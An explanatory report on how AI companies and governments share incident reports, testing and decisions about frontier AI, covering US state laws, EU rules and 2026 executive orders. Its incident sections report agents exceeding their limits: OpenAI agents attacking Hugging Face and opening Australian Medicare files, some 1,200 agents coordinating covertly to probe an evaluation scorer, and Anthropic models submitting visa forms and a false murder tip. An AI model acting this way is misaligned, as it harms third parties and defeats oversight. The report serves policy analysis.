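# How AI companies and governments should share information and decisions about superintelligence, and the conflicts of interest of company policy staff

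## Why companies and governments need each other on superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No AI is generally agreed to have reached that level, but a few private companies say that their models may soon surpass people at most intellectual work, and they know more than outsiders about how close that is. Governments know less, but they make the law and answer to voters. Their dealings with the companies now include reporting duties, government tests, voluntary promises and an open dispute over who should decide whether a dangerous project goes ahead. These dealings also involve the companies' policy staff, who help shape the rules their own employers will have to follow.

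The companies discussed here are frontier developers, or labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which many reports still call xAI. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. However, he thought it was a step back in usefulness and kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

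Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. In practice, recursive self-improvement begins with internal deployment, because a model has to be in use inside the company before it can help build its successor.

### "Super Intelligence" is not superintelligence

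Since 29 September 2026, US executive branch agencies have been under orders to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full, sets this rule. The new term sounds almost the same as "superintelligence" but refers to AI in general. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including a film recommender.

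In the week before the order, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) both pointed out that "super intelligence" already had a meaning. President Trump justified the change in his UN speech of 22 September by saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times interpreted the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's poor standing with the public. The new name does not change the technology or the rules. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* describes Marine Corps guidance under which security, privacy and acquisition rules stay the same.

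The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses the older sense of the word. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The second half of that definition could cover a dangerous system that doesn't surpass humans in most fields. Even so, such a system is very different from the film recommender, and anyone who reads "a ban on superintelligence" using the executive order's definition will misunderstand the bill.

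The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed legislative language for a definition that reflects the capabilities of current systems. No such text appears to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would "soon be making that term mandatory". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reported finding no account of who would have to use it, or how. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and Arnold & Porter warned companies that a broader or narrower one would change which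 products fall under every law that relies on it.

### The public bodies

Two government bodies do most of the direct examination of frontier models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both began in 2023 as "safety" institutes, took their present names in 2025, and rely heavily on the labs' cooperation for early access to models. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal authority because it supervises compliance with the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

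In the US, states have done much of the lawmaking on frontier AI. California and New York have both enacted laws. The federal government can weigh in on state bills, as it did in Utah. HB 286, written by a Republican, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the White House, also under a Republican, wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

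At the federal level there is also the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
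- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Associated Press does not mention. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority and no budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its only firm task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role of the federal government. The report is due within 120 days, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, which means by 1 February 2027 if the count starts on the day of the announcement. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that the Force will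 look at how companies report AI breaches and hacks, and at how the government could respond better "using existing authorities". If the Force keeps to that wording, its review will not start with a request for new powers.

The individual members do have powers in their other jobs. The group is meant to coordinate with AI companies, but Ferguson's FTC is investigating two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Kupor, by contrast, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will be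 the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group.

### What each side lacks

A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to ask the company that trained it. Testing requires the model, computers to run it on and people who know what to test for, and the AI companies have most of all three. The government is also a customer. America.gov, a federal portal, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer the public's questions about passports and Medicare, MeriTalk reported. Officials therefore have to question, and may one day have to restrain, companies whose systems the government uses to serve the public.

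AI labs cannot order a rival to stop, arrest a spy or sign a treaty, as a government can. They also cannot see the classified intelligence that would show how far a foreign programme has come or who is trying to steal their models. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, recognises the roles of both industry and government in its opening lines. It credits American leadership to the industry's talent, then says that advanced AI raises national security considerations that need coordinated action across agencies. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a machine-made summary of the order that no editor had yet reviewed, lists among the order's measures classified benchmarking of AI models, which no company could set up by itself.

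A lab also has no mandate from the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and many of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Still, the result gives little reason to think that people are content to leave AI to the companies.

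In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes this dependence from the industry's side. He looks back on a three-step plan he published in September. Anthropic could take the first step alone, by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. The second step, governing the pace of AI, needs democratic governments and the industry together. The third combines coordination with China and export controls, and only a government can do either. Amodei's company gains if its rivals have to slow down when it does, but the division of labour he describes still holds because it follows from what the law lets a company do.

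People who accept all this still draw opposite conclusions from it. The June order says that the US leads because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". On that view, the state needs the labs to stay ahead and should ask little of them. Amodei wants binding rules but describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Casar rejects the bargain, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his reply to Amodei: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei and Casar disagree mainly about whether anyone can build such a system safely. If Amodei is right that it is possible, sharing information and control with government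 is worth the trouble, but if he is wrong, sharing them better would not make the system safe.

### Why release comes too late

After a company trains a frontier model, it uses the model on its own code and experiments. If the model is good at that work, it speeds up development of the next one. Release may come weeks or months later, or never. Before then, the company decides how much access to give the model, how closely to monitor it and whether to let it help train a successor. Much AI regulation is triggered by public release, which makes sense for consumer products because nobody outside the company encounters them before they go on sale, but is too late to affect these decisions. Risks also arise before release, as with the escapes that the FTC is investigating, which began in test environments.

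Lawmakers can also use the amount of computing in a training run as a trigger. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of that, and would bar companies from training covered systems or deploying unreleased ones during its proposed pause. A computing threshold takes effect early, but it doesn't measure what the company does with the trained model.

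Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models. His November proposals, as Common Dreams summarises them, would require assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. They also suggest a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help develop a more advanced one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

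How much a delay of a few months matters depends on how fast the work inside the labs is changing, and outsiders rely heavily on the companies' own accounts to judge that. Amodei writes that "everything is happening faster" and that AI is passing human abilities in one domain after another, a claim that deserves some suspicion because he is describing his own industry's product. OpenAI has shared measurements of its base models' perplexity over time and suggested them as a gauge of progress, as thezvi reported. But perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it is weak evidence of how much of a lab's research AI now does. Anthropic's timetable gives a better sense of scale. According to a post by Amodei that Common Dreams reproduces, the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and its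 alignment with what its makers intend. Anthropic considered that delay long enough to announce, while the Super Intelligence Force has four months just to write its report.

The rest of the subject depends on three questions: who must be told what a company has built and how it is using it, who may order a stop, and who answers for the result if the decision turns out badly. In the US at the end of 2026, the rules on who must be told are a patchwork that varies by state. The power to stop lies mostly with the company, although the government restricted models in June. Accountability is the least settled of the three. A chief executive answers to a board and the Force answers to the president, but the people who would suffer in a catastrophe can hold them to account only by voting or going to court.

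### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed who will take up these questions in Washington. Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reported that Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take their seats in January 2027. Trump has vowed to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress, so hearings and subpoenas may come well before any statute. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

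| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders publish an essay on governing superintelligence |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an order that makes developers report large training runs |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit; the UK and US announce the institutes that become UK AISI and CAISI |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
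| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, its frontier AI law |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409; the government restricts models |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce their bills to ban artificial superintelligence |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the renaming order; six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
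| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win the House and the Senate |
| 5 November 2026 | The Justice Department announces its own task force |
| 28 November 2026 | Proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" falls due |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes his principles for legislation |
| 1 December 2026 | Senate Democrats re-elect Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI |

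## What companies tell governments, and when

A law that requires AI companies to report to a government has to specify what event triggers a report, what the report must contain, who receives it, when it is due, who may see it, and what the recipient may do with it. A mistake in any one of these can make the requirement useless.

If lawmakers require reports only of incidents that cause mass casualties, officials won't hear about the smaller failures that come before, but if the requirement is vague, the company decides what counts. Reports can also contain too little information. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all of that in four sentences without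 explaining the cause or saying whether its other models have the same fault.

The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. An emergency office in California can do little about an intrusion into a foreign government's computers. The deadline's starting point often matters more than its length. If the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, it never starts for a company that doesn't read its agents' logs.

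Companies write more freely when they expect a report to stay confidential, but confidentiality keeps other labs from learning about a problem they may share. The rules on permitted use determine whether the recipient can forward the report, publish it or use it to prosecute the company that sent it. If an agency can't forward a report about an attack, it can't use the report to warn the agency being attacked. But a company will have its lawyers write the report if it expects the report to be used against it in court.

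### Four kinds of information

Three American states have enacted reporting duties for frontier developers: California in SB 53, New York in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Much of the wording is identical. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each law has separate provisions for what a model can do, how the company uses it internally, how well the company secures it, and safety incidents.

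Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly evaluation, so a model that only the company's own engineers use never triggers this duty. Officials who want the results earlier depend on government testing arrangements, which are mostly cooperative.

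California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Under a quarterly schedule, even the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes could end before the state had read anything about the new model. The summaries also cover only the assessments a company has made. They need not disclose how much of the company's research is now done by AI, which is what an official worried about recursive self-improvement would most want to know.

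The security provisions require a large developer to describe publicly how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. But the theft of those weights counts as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the company would have no duty under this clause to tell any of the three states unless someone was hurt as a result. SB 53's chapter on employee protections uses a wider definition that includes damage to property, so California's lawmakers evidently had broader wording available.

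Incidents have the most detailed rules. A "critical safety incident" in all three states is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

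The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed.

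### How the deadlines differ

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Duty applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
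| Illinois, SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

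The starting dates for the two newer state laws come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and from a summary of the Illinois act by Carahsoft, a government technology vendor. The law firm Fisher Phillips says New York's 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in negotiations over the bill.

Under the "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once a company knows enough to believe that an incident has probably happened, even if it is still investigating. If it had to report only after determining that an incident occurred, it could delay the report by continuing to investigate. California's statute doesn't define "discovering," which could mean either reasonable belief or a determination. None of these tests helps if the company hasn't looked for incidents. All three states also require a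 developer to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. A start-up with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue would not face that fine.

The EU's AI Act uses a much lower threshold of harm. Its "serious incidents" include a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five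 for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The five-day deadline applies to the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

The Commission can also demand information from companies. It issued its first binding requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over these providers took effect. Officials choose the subject of a request, and the company can face a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. This partly corrects the weakness of a reporting duty, which leaves the company to decide whether something has happened that it must report, but officials have to know enough to ask the right question.

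### What the companies promised in their own frameworks

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law now relies on them. Signatories to the EU code must give theirs to the AI Office, and California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. These rules constrain a company more when it has worded its promises firmly.

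*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on established risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each score comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

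Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved a great deal by copying competitors. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in risk governance, which includes openness to outsiders. The median there was 20%, and the combined score was 75%.

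The wording explains some of this. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often no statement of who had the final word. Promises to inform a government have the same problem. An official could check a promise to notify the authorities within three days of crossing a dangerous capability threshold by comparing dates. But "we may notify the authorities" allows the company to say nothing, and "we aim to notify the authorities" allows it to try and fail, which nobody outside the company can distinguish from not trying. Companies have a fair reason for such language, since they are writing about capabilities that don't exist yet, but a government can't plan around a promise that can't be broken.

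Vague wording can also protect a company legally. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's SB 53. The less a developer commits to, the less it can violate, so the company that makes the clearest promises faces the greatest risk of a fine. New York's law discourages vague wording by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one.

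The study scores written commitments, which may not match practice. A lab with a weak document might still telephone officials sooner than a lab with a strong one. The study also acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. But officials who must decide in advance whether to rely on a company have little besides its document to go on.

### The Medicare files

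On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on the date in August, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it probably did not cover the case. The files were not model weights. Nobody reported a death or injury, let alone 50, and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself to get around the company's controls, in a way that pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe, and opening somebody else's files doesn't meet that description.

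If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it under California's rules. OpenAI discovered it in August, so the deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September. A report on 10 September would have been on time if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the federal government but has no duty to tell Australia.

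The New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force, would probably have excluded the incident too, because they use the same definition. If the incident had qualified, and if OpenAI had known enough to reasonably believe so on the day it first learned of the matter, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen between 4 August and 3 September, and OpenAI would have missed it by at least a week.

The EU's rules come closest to covering this incident, because the code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require mass casualties. Its five-day reporting deadline would have fallen between 6 August and 5 September. But the files were Australian, so the Commission would have had to decide whether an incident outside the EU counted, and whether its rules covered the agent's model. Even if it decided yes on both, the report would have gone to Brussels rather than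 to Australia.

So the government that owned the files depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell it. A shorter deadline would have done little about most of the delay, because all these deadlines start only after the company has found out. A duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet, and to review their logs within a set time, would have addressed the delay in June and July. A further duty to notify the owner of the affected system would have settled who had to be told.

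Few governments have a channel ready for such news. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were evident gaps in how risk information is shared across borders.

### Who found out about Hugging Face and the visa forms

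OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. If the incident qualified under SB 53, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August.

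It is debatable whether the incident qualified. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. One argument that the law applied is that the hidden communication deceived the developer. OpenAI could reply that this all happened during an evaluation, but the exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was meant to test hacking. Outsiders cannot use California's public records law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt. The state's first annual summary, which will be anonymised and aggregated, is not due before January 2027.

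The METR investigation included details that a "short and plain statement" would have left out. It reported the number of agents and said that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An official deciding whether other labs face the same danger needs that sort of detail, because every lab scores its models.

OpenAI's disclosure also led to others. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began looking through its own transcripts in July, after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic says the review began on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, identified three incidents the next day, and notified its evaluation partner and the three affected organisations on 27 July, four days after the review began.

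In August, however, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its automated scan had overlooked and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. METR had not yet examined anything when Anthropic found the incident, so preparing for the review was enough to uncover it. The terms of METR's investigation are generous, but Anthropic, which commissioned it, chose them. SecurityWeek reports that METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

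The wider search found that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's live website during testing, 19 in August and one in May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August batch to 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), citing the *New York Times*, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. Anthropic told the department on Thursday 8 October, and the department confirmed this publicly the next day. If the 2026 dates are right, Anthropic told the department more than five weeks after the last application and more than four months after the first. Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026), relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that the forms were incomplete and the department did not process them. The department also said the model had not compromised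 or hacked its systems.

The Philadelphia police waited longer to be told. On 18 July another Anthropic model, which was supposed to be doing example tasks on web pages, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through the force's website. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. PJ Media, citing the police, reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, nine days later and 81 days after the tip was sent. The 81 days are almost as long as Australia waited, and in both cases most of the time passed before the company knew.

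No state law required Anthropic to report either case, since a false tip and 20 unfinished forms fall far short of a catastrophe. Both are still worth reporting, because models were using live government websites they should not have been using, and a tip that got through the filter could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

### Clayton's case for mandatory reporting

The day the State Department confirmed the applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent it from happening again. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. It also called the process a fundamental national security obligation, according to TGCOM24's *Anthropic*, an Italian report that relays Axios. PJ Media noted that the statement named no penalty for companies that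 stay silent.

Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, gave his reasons in a television interview on 17 October, which MeriTalk reported. He said that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" and that it is making the labs address any harm. He wants a timely and comprehensive process for companies and federal agencies to spot potential harms and coordinate their response. He gave the visa applications as an example, saying that the Force had told Anthropic at once to help the affected bodies patch their systems and to prevent it from happening again.

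Clayton also held that a company is responsible for what its agent does, even when the agent acts autonomously. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites. A company that accepts this responsibility has a reason to warn the victim before it understands the cause, whereas one that regards its agent's behaviour as an accident of the technology may wait. He presented the plan as building on the promises in the White House Accord, and he wanted the dialogue to keep the government informed without "holding people back".

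His example supports a duty to disclose, because the Force could tell Anthropic what to do only after Anthropic had come forward. But a rule of immediate disclosure would not have helped while the applications sat unnoticed in the company's transcripts, so the duty would also have to include looking for such incidents. The Force's announcement also did not define which incidents companies must report. If every unexpected form submission counts, agencies may receive more reports than they can read, but if only serious harm counts, Clayton's own example would not qualify. One workable rule would require quick notice to the affected agency for any unauthorised use of a government system, and a full report for anything that caused harm or could have. It is also unclear whether notification is mandatory yet. Eight days after the Force called it "not optional", MeriTalk described the Force as still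 considering mandatory requirements.

A federal rule could replace much of the state reporting. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require the developer to send it copies of the reports at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. Illinois would accept the federal rule only if federal law also required independent audits. A federal duty as loosely worded as the Force's October statement would probably not meet those conditions.

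### Trade secrets, liability and leaks

Developers' main worries about telling a government more are that a report could reveal trade secrets, become evidence against the company, or leak. The state laws address each worry, though not always completely.

Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, in as much detail as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from state public records laws. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass a report on, while those in New York "may" consider it. Developers can reasonably object to New York's weaker wording, but a report of what an agent did to someone else's computer rarely needs to explain how the company trained the agent.

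Liability is harder because a company may know very little within 72 hours, and a mistaken early account could damage it in court later. All three states let developers amend a report, and New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of the acts themselves. In New York, a large developer also keeps the right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as the governor's attempt to "dampen the sting of liability".

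None of the three laws stops the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois the attorney general receives the reports and is also the only official who can sue for penalties, so company lawyers will advise caution. But a regulator that could never act on the reports would have no way to deal with a company that reported the same failure every month. Lawmakers could protect prompt and honest reports of near misses while still allowing prosecution for actual harm and concealment.

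To guard against leaks, the California Legislature limits access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know. But California may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and a copy held by a federal agency comes under federal disclosure law, which has its own exemption for confidential business information. The New York State Legislature added an express disclosure exemption for reports that its office forwards to other government bodies, but that exemption can't bind a federal agency.

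Governments want secrecy too. Engadget reported that Anthropic left the affected agencies out of its October report at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The report also did not give the number of incidents. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, considered the disclosure insufficient and urged the company to look further into the causes, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article relaying the *Washington Post*. A confidential report could give officials the agencies' names, the number of incidents and their causes without revealing those weaknesses to attackers. At the moment, the company decides what such a report would contain in a case like this.

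## Government testing and restriction of models

Officials who can run a frontier model themselves depend less on what its developer chooses to tell them. But they still need the developer to provide the model, and they need to decide beforehand what results would worry them. In June 2026 the US government restricted two models before it had published any standard for models to meet.

### How a test works

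Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to supply a model, so they need the company's agreement before they can test one. CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and they cover major new models before and after release. Such an agreement has to settle how long the testers have, who may see the model and what the testers may publish.

The company then gives the testers access to the model, usually over a connection to its own computers so that the weights stay there. The model's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while a test with them off measures what someone could get by stealing the weights or by finding a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards. Officials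 need both results because a model that refuses to hack for customers might still hack very well for someone who has stolen the weights.

Most tests give the model a task whose outcome testers can check. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. To test hacking, evaluators can give a model a deliberately vulnerable computer and see whether it gets in. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or another week.

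Tests of this kind can also go wrong. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside UK AISI's testing environments. A government testing such models needs containment at least as good as a lab's.

The developer normally sees the results, and the institutes may publish a summary, as they did in 2024. Neither institute can block a release, even of a dangerous model, so the company decides what to do about a bad result. In the 2024 test, publicly known jailbreaks defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic still released the model. Other models of the time had the same weakness, and none could do much damage.

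In June 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, described CAISI's troubles in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Senior officials had fired its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his hiring. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the time after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. They could not even communicate with other agencies. By June, the White House had given the main role in testing to an intelligence agency.

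### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had worried that the earlier version could weaken America's technological lead. The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model before it went to outside partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the final text cut this to 30 days.

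The White House order gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
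- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though many accounts, including PBS's and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describe them as a wait before public release. The partners may get the model well before the public does, and the order sets no interval between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model for two days would still fit the order's description.

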